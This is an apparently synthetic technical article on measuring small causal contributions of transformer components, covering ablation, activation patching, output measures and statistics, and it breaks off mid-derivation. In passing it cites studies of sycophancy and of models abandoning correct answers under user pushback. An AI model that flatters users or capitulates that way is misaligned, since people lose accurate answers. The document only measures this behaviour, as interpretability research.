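# Measuring Small Causal Contributions of Individual Components in Language Models

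## Components, interventions and the statistics used here

A language model consists of many parts that each do some of the computation, and researchers often want to know which of them produce a given behaviour. They usually find out by changing the output of one part while the model runs and measuring how much the model's answer changes. This is a standard method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does by the computations inside it. Researchers tend to test every part of some type, hundreds or thousands in one experiment, and they usually find that a few have large effects while most have effects close to zero.

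Some of those near-zero effects are real and others are noise. Distinguishing them is mostly a statistical problem, but it starts with the architecture, which determines what can count as a component and what it means to remove one.

### How a transformer computes its scores

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it would fit next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Between input and output, the model holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text. This vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use because experiments on it run on a laptop.

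Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this vector the residual stream and described it as a running sum. It starts out as an embedding, a learned vector for the token at that position, and every layer adds something to it. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the stream at position $i$, at the entrance to a given layer, as

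$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_{c} \Delta_c(i)$$

where $t_i$ is the token, $\mathrm{pos}(i)$ is a learned vector for the position, and $\Delta_c(i)$ is whatever component $c$ has added, summed over all components in earlier layers. (Many newer models bring position in by another route and have no $\mathrm{pos}$ term.) The equation is exact, and it is the reason one can speak of a single component's contribution at all.

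Attention heads move information from one position to another. A head gives the current position and each earlier one a weight, and the weights sum to one. It uses these weights to average vectors computed from the stream at those positions, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Code usually stacks the averages from all the heads in a layer and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to running each head separately and adding the results, so it makes sense to remove a single head. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

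An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and consists of neurons. Each neuron measures how far the stream points in one direction, puts that number through a nonlinear function, and adds the corresponding multiple of its own fixed vector to the stream. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries, which gives GPT-2 small about 37,000 neurons in total. A layer is a set of heads followed by an MLP. Heads and neurons differ greatly in size, but both add to the same stream, so *Weight Patching* (2026) can put them in one list of candidates for intervention. The word "component" covers all of these, from neurons to whole layers, and also a single connection between two parts.

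After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream into logits. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the sum of the separate products, so each component's addition to the stream makes its own addition to every logit. Calculating these additions to the logits is called direct logit attribution. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes the map from stream to logits as only approximately linear. It is not exactly linear because a normalisation step rescales the stream by an amount that depends on everything in it.

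Direct attribution also omits a component's indirect effects. A head in the second layer changes the input to every later head and MLP, and therefore what they add. To measure these effects as well, one has to change the component and let the rest of the model run.

### Ablation and patching on one prompt

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested copying with prompts made of four common words, a full stop, and the first three words again. One might look like this:

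> river candle tiger window. river candle tiger

The right next word is "window", and only the earlier list points to it.

The baseline run puts this prompt through the unmodified model and records the log-probability of "window", which is the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that word, measured in nats. Zero nats means certainty, and more negative values mean the word is less likely. GPT-2 small averaged −0.83 nats on Huang's prompts, which corresponds to a probability of about 44%.

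The changed run uses the same prompt and the same weights, but the experimenter overwrites one head's output with something else and lets all later parts compute from there. Overwriting it with zeros is zero ablation; overwriting it with the head's average output over many texts is mean ablation. Suppose the log-probability of "window" now comes out at −1.24 nats, or about 29%. The effect of the head is the difference, baseline minus changed run:

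$$\text{effect} = \log p_{\text{baseline}} - \log p_{\text{changed}} = -0.83 - (-1.24) = 0.41 \text{ nats}$$

A positive effect means the head supports the behaviour, while a negative effect, which does occur, means the model copies better without it. Because the measure is a logarithm, an effect of 0.41 nats always means that removing the head reduces the probability to about two thirds of its original value. The experimenter averages the effect over many prompts, then moves on to the next head.

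Activation patching differs only in where the replacement comes from. It needs a second prompt, the donor, for instance

> river candle tiger bottle. river candle tiger

The experimenter runs the donor prompt and saves the head's output at the last position, then runs the original prompt with the saved output in place of the head's own. If the head carries the identity of the word to copy, "window" loses probability and "bottle" gains some. The two prompts have almost everything else in common, since both are repeating lists of English nouns, so the patch leaves most of this shared information unchanged and tests the effect of the word's identity.

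Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, make the same point with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". A donor prompt about the Louvre changes the landmark but keeps the language, while an Italian prompt about the Colosseum changes only the language. Ablation disturbs the model if the component matters for any of these properties, so a drop after ablation is harder to interpret. Heimersheim and Nanda call the donor the source, and other names for patching include causal tracing and interchange intervention.

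### Why small effects matter

Some behaviours seem to depend almost entirely on a few heads. If all behaviours did, the contributions of the other heads would matter little. In *Representations in Motion* (2026), patching most heads one at a time did little or nothing, while patching a handful of top-ranked heads together recovered most of the behavioural effect. Patching the same number of randomly chosen heads recovered almost none of it.

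Wang tested copying in GPT-2 small by giving the model blocks of 128 random tokens, each followed by an exact copy, and measuring how much better it predicted the copy than the original. Five of the model's heads are known as induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Freezing those five at their average output removed 60.8% of the advantage. Wang also sorted the heads into groups by how well their weight matrices align, and one group of 30 contained all five induction heads. Freezing the whole group removed 94.7% of the advantage, while random sets of 30 heads from the same layers removed a median of 1.9%.

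About a third of the copying advantage disappears only when another 25 heads are also removed, and Wang calls those heads "individually near-inert". We can't tell from these figures whether the 25 each contribute a little all the time or mostly become active once the five are removed. Either way, a list of the top ten heads would miss most of them.

How much a top-ten list of heads misses varies a great deal, even between models on the same task. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models a picture of, say, a blue strawberry and asked what colour strawberries usually are. They then ablated the heads that seemed to support the answer from memory. Ablating all 21 such heads together in Qwen-VL 7B switched the answer to the colour in the picture in 68.4% of the examples. PaliGemma 3B had only 8 such heads, and ablating them switched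 the answer in 95.9%. A top-ten list could include all 8 heads in PaliGemma but would miss at least 11 of the 21 in Qwen-VL.

*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports an extreme case in its study of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. The top ten heads, ablated together, accounted for only 1.6–4.4% of the causal output of the full layers. A table ranking those heads would not, on its own, show how small their combined contribution was.

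### Three meanings of "small"

The five heads that Huang selected as the strongest had an average effect of 0.412 nats, compared with 0.029 nats for heads drawn at random. Whether either effect is small depends on what it is compared with.

One option is to compare the effect with the whole behaviour, but this requires a zero point, meaning the score the model would get if the behaviour were absent. The result can vary greatly with that choice. Zero nats can't be the zero point because it represents certainty, so dividing 0.412 by the baseline of 0.83 doesn't give a useful ratio. If a model without copying would still guess among the four words in the list, it would score −1.39 nats. The whole behaviour would then be worth 0.56 nats, and 0.412 would be about three quarters of it. If the model would instead guess among all of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, it would score −10.8 nats, and 0.412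 would be about 4% of the behaviour. Wang's percentages avoid this problem because the model's score on the random tokens when they first appear provides a natural zero point.

A component's effect can also be compared with the effects of other components. On Huang's prompts, the selected heads had about fourteen times the effect of random ones. A head with an effect of 0.1 nats would be well above the random average there but have only a quarter of the effect of the top five. In a model where no head exceeded 0.2 nats, it would count as one of the main heads. This comparison ranks components but does not establish how much of the behaviour any of them accounts for. When a few heads dominate, the average over all heads is also a poor guide to a typical head's effect.

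Last, an effect can be small relative to measurement error, meaning that a fresh set of prompts could easily have given zero or the opposite sign. This is unrelated to the effect's importance. With enough prompts, a researcher can clearly distinguish an effect of 0.029 nats (a 3% cut in the probability of the right word) from zero, but with too few, they may be unable to do so even for a head with ten times that effect.

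### Standard errors, bootstrap intervals and null distributions

Ablating a head on $n$ prompts gives $n$ effects, which vary from prompt to prompt. The standard error of their average is the typical distance between that average and the average over an unlimited supply of such prompts. For independent prompts, the estimate is $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the effects. Huang's 0.412 comes from 100 prompts, and the uncertainty range published with it implies a standard error of about 0.03. If the effects of a head with a true average effect of 0.029 varied as much, its average over 100 prompts would typically be only about one standard error from zero, too close to distinguish from no effect. Its effects may well vary less, but one would have to check.

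The bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by resampling. It draws 100 prompts at random with replacement from the original 100, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recomputes the average. After a couple of thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recomputed averages is the bootstrap interval. For Huang's five heads, it runs from 0.353 to 0.474. The resampled units have to be independent. If one question produces several test conversations, they should be drawn or left out together, since otherwise the interval will usually be too narrow.

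A null distribution is the set of values a statistic would take if the effect being tested did not exist. Researchers often build one by randomizing what they are testing. Huang drew five heads at random and averaged their effects, repeating this 1,000 times. None of these averages reached the observed 0.412. The p-value is the share of the null distribution at least as extreme as the observed result, here $(0+1)/(1000+1)$, or about 0.001. The added ones prevent a finite number of draws from producing a p-value of exactly zero.

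The middle 90% of those random averages ran from −0.033 to 0.113. On a chart that range looks like a bootstrap interval, but its width comes from differences between heads rather than between prompts. The null hypothesis here is that the five heads are nothing special compared with other heads, so a head could have a real effect and still fail to beat it.

### Three recurring studies

Many of the numbers in later sections come from three preprints, which are papers that researchers post online without waiting for peer review.

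Huang zeroed each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads in turn on 200 copying prompts, choosing the five strongest heads on half of the prompts and measuring them on the other half. Huang compared these five with random heads and with random heads from the same layers, and used separate addition problems to check whether the chosen heads matter for copying in particular.

Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, tested Qwen3.6-27B, a 64-layer model, on prompts that contained a short passage, a table assigning symbols to languages, and a question such as which symbol matches the passage's language. The experiment replaced activations at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, with activations from a donor prompt whose passage was in another language. Mazaheri varied the layer and component being patched to find where information about the language is moved to that position,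 repeated several of these sweeps with different prompt-donor pairings, and bootstrapped over prompts.

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, asked eight models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters trivia questions from a pool of 568 and had a simulated user object to the answers. They compared activations from conversations where the model gave up a correct answer with those from conversations where it kept one, took the average difference as a direction in the residual stream, and tested that direction against the same calculation with shuffled labels. In three of the models, they then removed the direction on held-out questions and counted how often the model still gave in. A direction is not a component as defined above, because many components can add to it, but measuring a modest effect of removing a direction raises the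 same statistical problems.

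## What is being estimated: the intervention and the output measure

The effect of 0.41 nats in the worked example depends on what the experimenter put in place of the head's output, on the output measure, and on the prompts averaged over. Together these choices define the estimand, the quantity the experimenter is trying to estimate. Two people who ablate the same head in the same model but choose different estimands can get different results without either making a mistake, and if the head's effect is small, even the sign can differ.

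Let $A_c(x)$ be the activation of component $c$ when the model runs on input $x$, and let $Y(x, a)$ be the output measure when the model runs on $x$ with that activation set to $a$. With a donor $d$, the effect of the component on this one input is

$$e_c(x, d) = Y\big(x, A_c(x)\big) - Y\big(x, A_c(d)\big)$$

This is still the baseline run minus the changed run, because $A_c(x)$ is the activation the component has without any intervention. Zero and mean ablation use a fixed vector instead of $A_c(d)$, so there is no donor.

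A positive effect still means support, provided that $Y$ goes up when the model does better. If $Y$ is a loss, which goes down when the model does better, the subtraction has to be reversed. The order also varies between papers. Huang uses the order given here, but Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, subtract the clean run's value from the patched run's, so a supporting component gets a negative score.

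The population effect is the average over inputs and donors:

$$\mu_c = \mathbb{E}_{(x,d)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[e_c(x, d)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution from which the experimenter draws prompts and their donors. An experiment estimates $\mu_c$ by averaging $e_c$ over a finite number of pairs. The effects vary from pair to pair, often a great deal, so $\mu_c$ depends on both the component and the distribution. Huang's estimand is the drop in the log-probability of the fourth word when zeros replace the head's output, averaged over lists of four common one-token English words. It does not measure the head's effect on longer lists or lists of numbers.

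### Direct and indirect effects

The formula comes from causal mediation analysis, a set of methods for separating the routes by which a cause reaches an outcome. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper first published in 2001, uses the example of a drug that gives patients a headache. They take aspirin for the headache, and the aspirin may affect the disease too. Write $Y_{t, Z_s}$ for a patient's outcome with the drug ($t=1$) or without it ($t=0$), when the patient takes the amount of aspirin they would have taken with the drug ($s=1$) or without it ($s=0$). Then

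$$\text{total effect} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{1,Z_1}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{0,Z_0}]$$

$$\text{natural direct effect} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{1,Z_0}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{0,Z_0}]$$

$$\text{natural indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{0,Z_1}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{0,Z_0}]$$

To measure the indirect effect, one withholds the drug but gives each patient the aspirin they would have taken because of it.

In a language model, switching from the original prompt to the donor prompt corresponds to giving the drug, and the component corresponds to the aspirin. Patching keeps the original prompt but gives the component the activation it would have had on the donor prompt. So $e_c$ is the natural indirect effect of switching prompts, through component $c$, with the sign reversed. Pearl notes that such effects are hard to measure in people, because measuring them requires observing the same patient both with and without treatment. But one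 can run a model on the same prompt repeatedly, so the effect for a single prompt and donor is exact, and sampling error arises only when generalising to other pairs.

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this method to gender bias in language models, with individual neurons and attention heads as the mediators. They found that the effects were concentrated in a small part of the network, and that some components amplified the bias while others reduced it.

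Pearl shows that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models, but not necessarily in other models. In one of his examples, a patient takes aspirin only if treated, and the drug works only together with aspirin. The direct effect is zero, because the drug does nothing without the extra aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing either, the indirect effect is also zero, yet the patient recovers with treatment and doesn't recover without it. A component whose activation matters only in combination with something else in the prompt can likewise have an effect of zero.

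Interpretability researchers also use "direct" and "indirect" to distinguish what a head itself adds to the logits from what it causes later components to add. $e_c$ includes both, and they can have opposite signs. If a head adds 0.50 to the lead of the right answer and a later head reads this and subtracts 0.45, patching the first head shows an effect of only 0.05. Path patching can separate the two effects, because it lets the replaced activation reach only one chosen later component (or the output) while everything else receives the original. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it for telling whether one component acts through a second or the second only adjusts the first's signal, since ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases.

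### What to put in place of the activation

| Replacement | What goes in | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | What does the model lose if the component adds nothing at all? |
| Mean | The average activation over many inputs | What does it lose if the component stops responding to the input? |
| Resampled | The activation from a randomly drawn input | What does it lose if the component responds to the wrong input? |
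| Chosen donor | The activation from an input that differs in one respect | Does the component carry this particular difference? |

An activation is the sum of an average and a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both. If a head adds nearly the same vector on every input, later layers were trained with that vector present, and removing it can disrupt them even if the head does nothing for the task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes this problem and gives some evidence for it. The experimenters built smaller models by keeping only the components that mattered for a task, and they had to keep more components to maintain good performance with zero ablation than with mean ablation. Presumably some of the extra components mattered only because zeroing them was so disruptive.

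Huang's results may contain some of this. Three of the five strongest heads are in the first layer. In the usual account, an induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer, so none of those three can be an induction head. They may prepare something that copying needs, or zeroing them may just disturb all the later layers. Huang says that replacing the zeros with mean or resampled values would be a natural check, but did not run it.

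Mean ablation preserves a component's average activation, so it can miss a contribution that is real but constant. If the mean is taken over the copying prompts, ablation preserves anything the head does on all of them, whereas if it is taken over ordinary web text, that contribution counts towards the effect. The mean may also be an activation the head never produces in practice. For example, if a head switches between two states, its mean lies somewhere between them.

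Resampling avoids that last problem, since every replacement is an activation the model produced. But it adds noise, which changes the size of the effect. Suppose the model chooses between two words, and only one head affects the choice. The head adds 1 to the correct word's lead in logits on half of the prompts and subtracts 1 on the other half. On a prompt where it adds 1, the correct word has a probability of 73%, which is a log-probability of −0.31 nats. Mean ablation sets the lead to zero, which gives 50%, or −0.69 nats, and an effect of 0.38. Resampling gives a lead of +1 half the time and −1 the other half, for an average log-probability of −0.81 nats and an effect of 0.50. The average is lower because the log-probability falls more when the lead drops by 1 than it rises when the lead grows by 1. So for a component that writes straight to the logits, resampling can't give a smaller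 average effect than mean ablation (leaving aside the final normalisation).

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead searches for the constant that makes the ablation least harmful. The search starts from the component's mean at each token position, computed over 20,000 samples. Zero and the mean are constants too, so if the search succeeds, neither can give a smaller effect on the inputs used for the search. A small effect that remains under optimal ablation is therefore hard to attribute to a badly chosen constant.

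A chosen donor is the most precise option, but it can only reveal components that respond to whatever differs between the two prompts. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested this with sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small correctly completes with "Mary". Earlier work had identified three heads, called name movers, that copy the right name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda made the second prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary", they detected at most one of the three. When they changed the first two names instead, they detected all three in almost every version of the experiment.

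Some experimenters create the second prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the key words. This avoids having to find a matching sentence, but it can push the model into states it never reaches on real text. In GPT-2 small, Zhang and Nanda found that one head in the first layer appeared to hurt performance when they used noise, though earlier evidence showed that it helps. On normal prompts, this head attends from the second "John" to the first, which signals that the name is a repeat. Under noise, this attention pattern largely disappeared. In a test of factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL, peak effects were two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words.

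How much the replacement matters also depends on the task. Méloux and colleagues looked for the connections in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that matter for completing a range of years with a later year. With mean replacement they selected 28 connections and with donor replacement only 16. The overlap they report implies that all 16 were among the 28, so 12 connections made the list only under mean replacement. On a task about subject-verb agreement, the two lists had 24 and 25 connections and differed by just one. (These effects come from a gradient-based approximation, not from patching every connection.)

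### Patching into a clean run or a corrupted one

So far the replacement has gone into a run on the original, or clean, prompt. One can also do the reverse: run the model on the altered, or corrupted, prompt and restore one component to its activation from the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda call the original direction noising and the reverse denoising. For denoising, the effect is

$$Y\big(d, A_c(x)\big) - Y\big(d, A_c(d)\big)$$

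where $Y$ still measures the answer that is right for the clean prompt. The order of subtraction is now patched minus unpatched, so that a positive number still means support.

Noising and denoising would agree if each component's contribution did not depend on the other components. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain why the two methods often disagree. Suppose the model gets the answer only if components A and B both have their clean activations (an AND gate). Corrupting either one in a clean run breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Restoring only one in a corrupted run does nothing, because the other is still corrupted, so denoising finds neither. Now suppose either component is enough on its own (an OR gate). Restoring either one in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back, so denoising finds both. Corrupting only one in a clean run has no effect, because the other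 still works, so noising finds neither.

Both situations occur in transformers. The first arises when a head relies on an earlier head, and something like the second arises with backup heads, which take over when another head fails. In another toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising finds both the head and the neuron, while denoising finds only the neuron. The neuron's clean activation already includes the head's contribution, so the head doesn't need to be restored as well. Denoising therefore tends to favour late components over the earlier ones that feed them.

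Noising tests whether a component is necessary when everything else is intact, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient when everything else is corrupted. Both tests are worth running before calling an effect negligible, but finding no effect in either doesn't prove that the component is irrelevant. Suppose the behaviour requires C together with either A or B. Noising A has no effect because B is still intact, and denoising A has no effect because C is still corrupted.

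### Zeroing the wrong slice

All of this assumes that the code changes the component it is supposed to change. Huang found that an existing implementation of head ablation, which nobody had checked, did not.

In GPT-2 small, the stacked outputs of a layer's 12 heads, 64 numbers each, make a vector of 768 numbers, and multiplying it by the output matrix $W_O$ gives 768 numbers again. If $z_h$ is the output of head $h$ and $W_h$ is the block of 64 rows in $W_O$ that belongs to it, the attention module returns

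$$y = \sum_{h=1}^{12} z_h W_h$$

Ablating head $h$ requires setting $z_h$ to zero before the multiplication. The faulty code instead set a block of 64 entries in $y$ to zero. Each entry of $y$ is a sum over all 12 heads, so this removed a small part of every head's contribution and left most of head $h$'s in place.

Removing a head is different from zeroing an entry of the layer's output. For example, if a layer has two heads that contribute (1, 1) and (2, −1), its output is their sum, (3, 0). Removing the first head should leave (2, −1), but zeroing the first entry leaves (0, 0).

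The mistake is easy to make because the vectors before and after the multiplication have the same length, so the code runs without an error. The output changes, and the resulting ranking of heads looks plausible. Huang compared the two methods on the copying task and found almost no relationship between their results. Across the 144 heads, the effects had a correlation of r = 0.057, and the two top-five lists had no heads in common. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001, and the top-five lists again had no overlap.

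The two methods disagreed by an average of 0.067 nats per head, which is about a sixth of the average effect of Huang's five strongest heads but more than twice the average effect of randomly drawn heads. More data would only have made the faulty method's estimate of the wrong quantity more precise. Direct tests of the code can catch such errors. Huang's tests check that the ablation sets exactly the intended 64 numbers to zero at the input to $W_O$, that it leaves the other numbers there unchanged, and that removing the ablation restores the original output.

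### Accuracy at its limits

GPT-2 small got none of Huang's 200 addition problems right, which used numbers from 1 to 20, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. The average log-probability of the right answer was −7.44 nats, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 0.06%. If removing a head halved this probability, the log-probability would fall by 0.69 nats, but accuracy would stay at 0.0%.

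On the copying task, the model's accuracy was at the other end of the scale, at 99.5%. An ablation can lower it only by changing which word the model ranks first. Suppose removing a head lowers the probability of the right word from 90% to 60%. This is an effect of 0.41 nats, about the average for Huang's top five. All the other words together now have 40%, so the right word still ranks first and accuracy doesn't change.

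Accuracy can also exaggerate small effects. If the right word scores only slightly higher than another, removing a head with a tiny effect can reverse their order, and the prompt then counts as a complete failure. Heimersheim and Nanda accept accuracy for confirming a finished explanation, where the question is whether the model gets the answer right, but advise against it when searching for components.

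Mazaheri measured the effect of the same patch with both a switching rate and a graded margin. When the patch covered only the last token of the question, the model switched to the answer implied by the donor's language 2.5 percentage points more often, which was within noise. The graded margin for the donor's answer rose by 0.55, with an interval of 0.27 to 0.83. So the patch had an effect, but usually one too small to change the model's choice. Patching twelve tokens instead of one raised the switching rate by about 34 percentage points.

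Rates of this kind also need a baseline that accounts for guessing. Mazaheri's model had four possible answers, so if a patch destroys the computation and the model guesses, it will give the donor's answer about 25% of the time. Because it almost never gives that answer in the clean run, the patch can appear to have carried over information from the donor. This error produced six confident false positives in one of Mazaheri's runs. Subtracting the average rate of the other wrong answers solved the problem, because guessing raises that rate just as much.

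### Logits, log-probabilities and probabilities

The step from the residual stream to the logits is nearly linear, so a component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit. But the resulting change in probability depends on everything else in the model. The following table shows the effect of a component that always adds 1 to the logit of the right answer.

| Probability without the component | Effect in logits | Effect in log-probability (nats) | Effect in probability (percentage points) |
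|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.98 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.38 | 23.1 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.006 | 0.6 |

Adding a small amount $\delta$ to the correct answer's logit changes its log-probability by about $(1-p)\,\delta$ and its probability by about $p(1-p)\,\delta$, where $p$ is the current probability. Averaging effects in log-probability therefore gives the most weight to prompts where $p is small$, while averaging effects in probability gives the most weight to prompts where $p$ is near $1/2$. As a result, two components that add the same amount to this logit, but on different prompts, can rank very differently.

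Probability also can't go below zero, and Zhang and Nanda show that this can hide a component that works against the right answer. Two heads in GPT-2 small, the negative name movers, reduce the model's preference for the right name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the original answer had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over heads, which for negative effects meant below −0.027. One of the two heads had an effect of −0.022, so they didn't detect it. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability in the corrupted run was 0.0005 and they detected neither head. They detected both heads in both experiments when they used the logit difference, which is the logit of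 the right name minus that of the wrong one.

Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, as do Heimersheim and Nanda. It has no floor or ceiling, and unlike the log-probability of "Mary", it is unaffected by components that raise the logits of all names equally. In denoising experiments, however, damage to the model can look like a partial recovery. The corrupted run usually favours the wrong name strongly, so any patch that damages the model and makes it less certain will lower the wrong name's logit. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest checking the two answers separately. The logit difference also requires a specific wrong answer, and many tasks don't have an obvious one. For those tasks, log-probability is a reasonable choice as long as the model isn't already close to certain.

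Another option is the KL divergence, which measures how far the whole output distribution has moved from the clean run's. It is useful when there is no single right answer. But it is never negative, so in a noising experiment it gives a helpful head and a harmful one the same sign. This is a particular problem for small effects. If a head raises the log-probability of the right answer on some prompts and lowers it by the same amount on others, the average effect is zero, but the average KL divergence is positive.

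### A rank that saturates

Mazaheri's study contains a striking example of a measure that hides a large difference. To see how strongly a layer represents the language of a passage, Mazaheri used a fixed linear map for each layer that turns the residual stream into scores for all 248,320 tokens in the vocabulary. The main measure was the percentile rank of the language's name, or the share of the vocabulary that does not score above it. (A change in this readout need not change the model's answer.)

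When the name rises from 25th place to first, its percentile rank increases by only 0.0001. When it rises from 100,000th place to 50,000th, which hardly matters, the increase is 0.2. In layers 40 to 44, on prompts that required the model to use the language, 92% of the readings were already above 0.999. Mazaheri therefore also computed the logarithm of the rank. In base 10, the move from 25th to first changes the logarithm by 1.4, and the move from 100,000th to 50,000th changes it by 0.3.

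The two measures lead to different conclusions from the same patches. Mazaheri compared the effect of patching at layer 39 with the largest effect anywhere below a window of middle layers. On the log scale, the effect at layer 39 was 25 to 38 times as large, depending on how prompts and donors were paired, and the lowest bound of any uncertainty interval was 17. With a log-probability margin, the ratio was 52 to 63. With the percentile rank, it was only 1.1 to 2.7, and every interval included 1, which would mean no difference. The percentile rank alone would have led to the conclusion that depth makes little difference.

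Saturation can also make two components look equal. When Mazaheri used the percentile rank at layer 39, the attention output had almost the same effect as the whole residual stream (0.0135 and 0.0137). On the log scale, the attention output had 85% of the stream's effect.

The choice of readout layer is part of the estimand. When Mazaheri patched in a donor's value at layer 33 and looked for it in a fixed set of later layers, the value was gone. A value patched in at layer 36 was about half as strong as one patched in at layer 39 or above. A late readout therefore measures whether the value survives, while a readout a few layers above the patch measures whether it arrived.

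### Dividing by a small number

Researchers often divide an effect by the size of the whole behaviour, so that they can compare prompts or tasks. Zhang and Nanda, for example, divide the change in logit difference by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. A score of 0 then means that the patch restored nothing, and 1 that it restored everything. The trouble starts when the gap on some prompt is close to zero:

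| Prompt | Change from the patch | Gap between clean and corrupted runs | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 3.00 | 0.30 |
| 2 | −0.20 | 0.05 | −4.00 |

The average change is +0.35, but the average of the normalised effects is −1.85, which suggests that the component does serious harm. The second prompt dominates the normalised average because the two runs barely differ on it, and for the same reason it provides little evidence about the behaviour.

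Ahtesham and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Atoms*, ran into this with a ratio of KL divergences. They intervened on learned directions in the residual stream, not on heads, and measured how far this moved the output distribution towards that of a second prompt:

$$R = 1 - \frac{\text{distance to the target after the intervention}}{\text{distance to the target before it}}$$

They left out the pairs of prompts with the smallest and largest 5% of starting distances, which reduced 500 pairs to about 450. Even so, when they removed 32 directions in Falcon3-7B, the median of $R$ was +0.169 and the mean was negative. $R$ can't exceed 1, because a distance can't be negative, but it has no lower limit. A few pairs that start close to the target can therefore lower the mean far more than any pair can raise it.

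Ahtesham and Zhong report the median for this reason, and it is probably the better guide here. It rose from 0.010 with one direction to 0.169 with 32, while the medians for two kinds of control intervention stayed near zero. But the median would look the same if the intervention did real harm on a minority of pairs. Checking for that would require the changes in distance before the division.

A simpler remedy is to average the change and the gap across prompts before dividing. In the two-prompt example, the total change is 0.70 and the total gap is 3.05, so the component restores 23% of the behaviour. This method gives more weight to prompts with a large gap, which is usually sensible because the others have hardly any behaviour to restore. It still fails if the average gap is close to zero, in which case it is better to report the undivided effect in logits or nats.

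## How much a measured effect varies, and how many inputs it takes

Even after choosing an estimand, an experimenter measures the effect on only a sample of the inputs that the estimand averages over. The likely error in the measured average depends on how much the effect varies between inputs and how many independent inputs are in the sample.

### Running both versions on the same input

Some prompts are much harder than others. Suppose the log-probability of the right answer has a standard deviation of 1 nat across prompts, with or without some component, and removing the component lowers it by 0.02 nats on average. An experimenter could run the intact model on $n$ prompts and the ablated model on $n$ others, then subtract the two averages. The variance of the result is

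$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_a^2}{n} = \frac{2}{n}$$

where $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_a$ are the standard deviations in the baseline and ablated runs. Most of this noise has nothing to do with the component. It arises because one set of prompts happens to be harder than the other.

Running both versions on the same prompts avoids the problem. The experimenter subtracts within each prompt, which gives an effect $e_i$ with variance

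$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_a^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_b\sigma_a$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two runs. Removing a minor component hardly changes which prompts are hard, so $\rho$ is close to 1. If it is 0.98, then $\sigma^2$ is 0.04 and the effects have a standard deviation of 0.2. When the prompts are independent, the variances of the $e_i$ add up, and the average $\bar{e}$ has

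$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{e}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Var}(e_i) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The paired and unpaired designs both use $2n$ runs, but pairing reduces the variance from $2/n$ to $0.04/n$. The unpaired design would need 50 times as many prompts to be equally precise.

Pairing makes the estimate more precise but does not change what it estimates. Aamir and Bin Adil seem to suggest otherwise. They compared two ways of objecting to a correct answer, one plain and one emotional, on the same 339 questions in Qwen2.5-14B. The model switched to a wrong answer only after the plain objection on 33 questions, and only after the emotional one on 10. They contrast this clear difference with overall rates of 19.5% and 18.8%, and conclude that the overall rates are misleading. But if those rates covered the same questions and counted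 the same outcome, they would differ by (33 − 10)/339, or 6.8 percentage points. They differ by only 0.7 points, so they must come from a different set of questions or count a different outcome.

### The sample size rule

The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. A two-sided test at the 5% level detects an effect when the measured average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true average effect is $\mu$, then over many repeated experiments the ratio of the measured average to its standard error is roughly normally distributed around $\mu/(\sigma/\sqrt{n})$, with a standard deviation of 1. In a normal distribution, 80% of the values lie above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the centre. For 80% power, the centre therefore has to be at 1.96 + 0.84:

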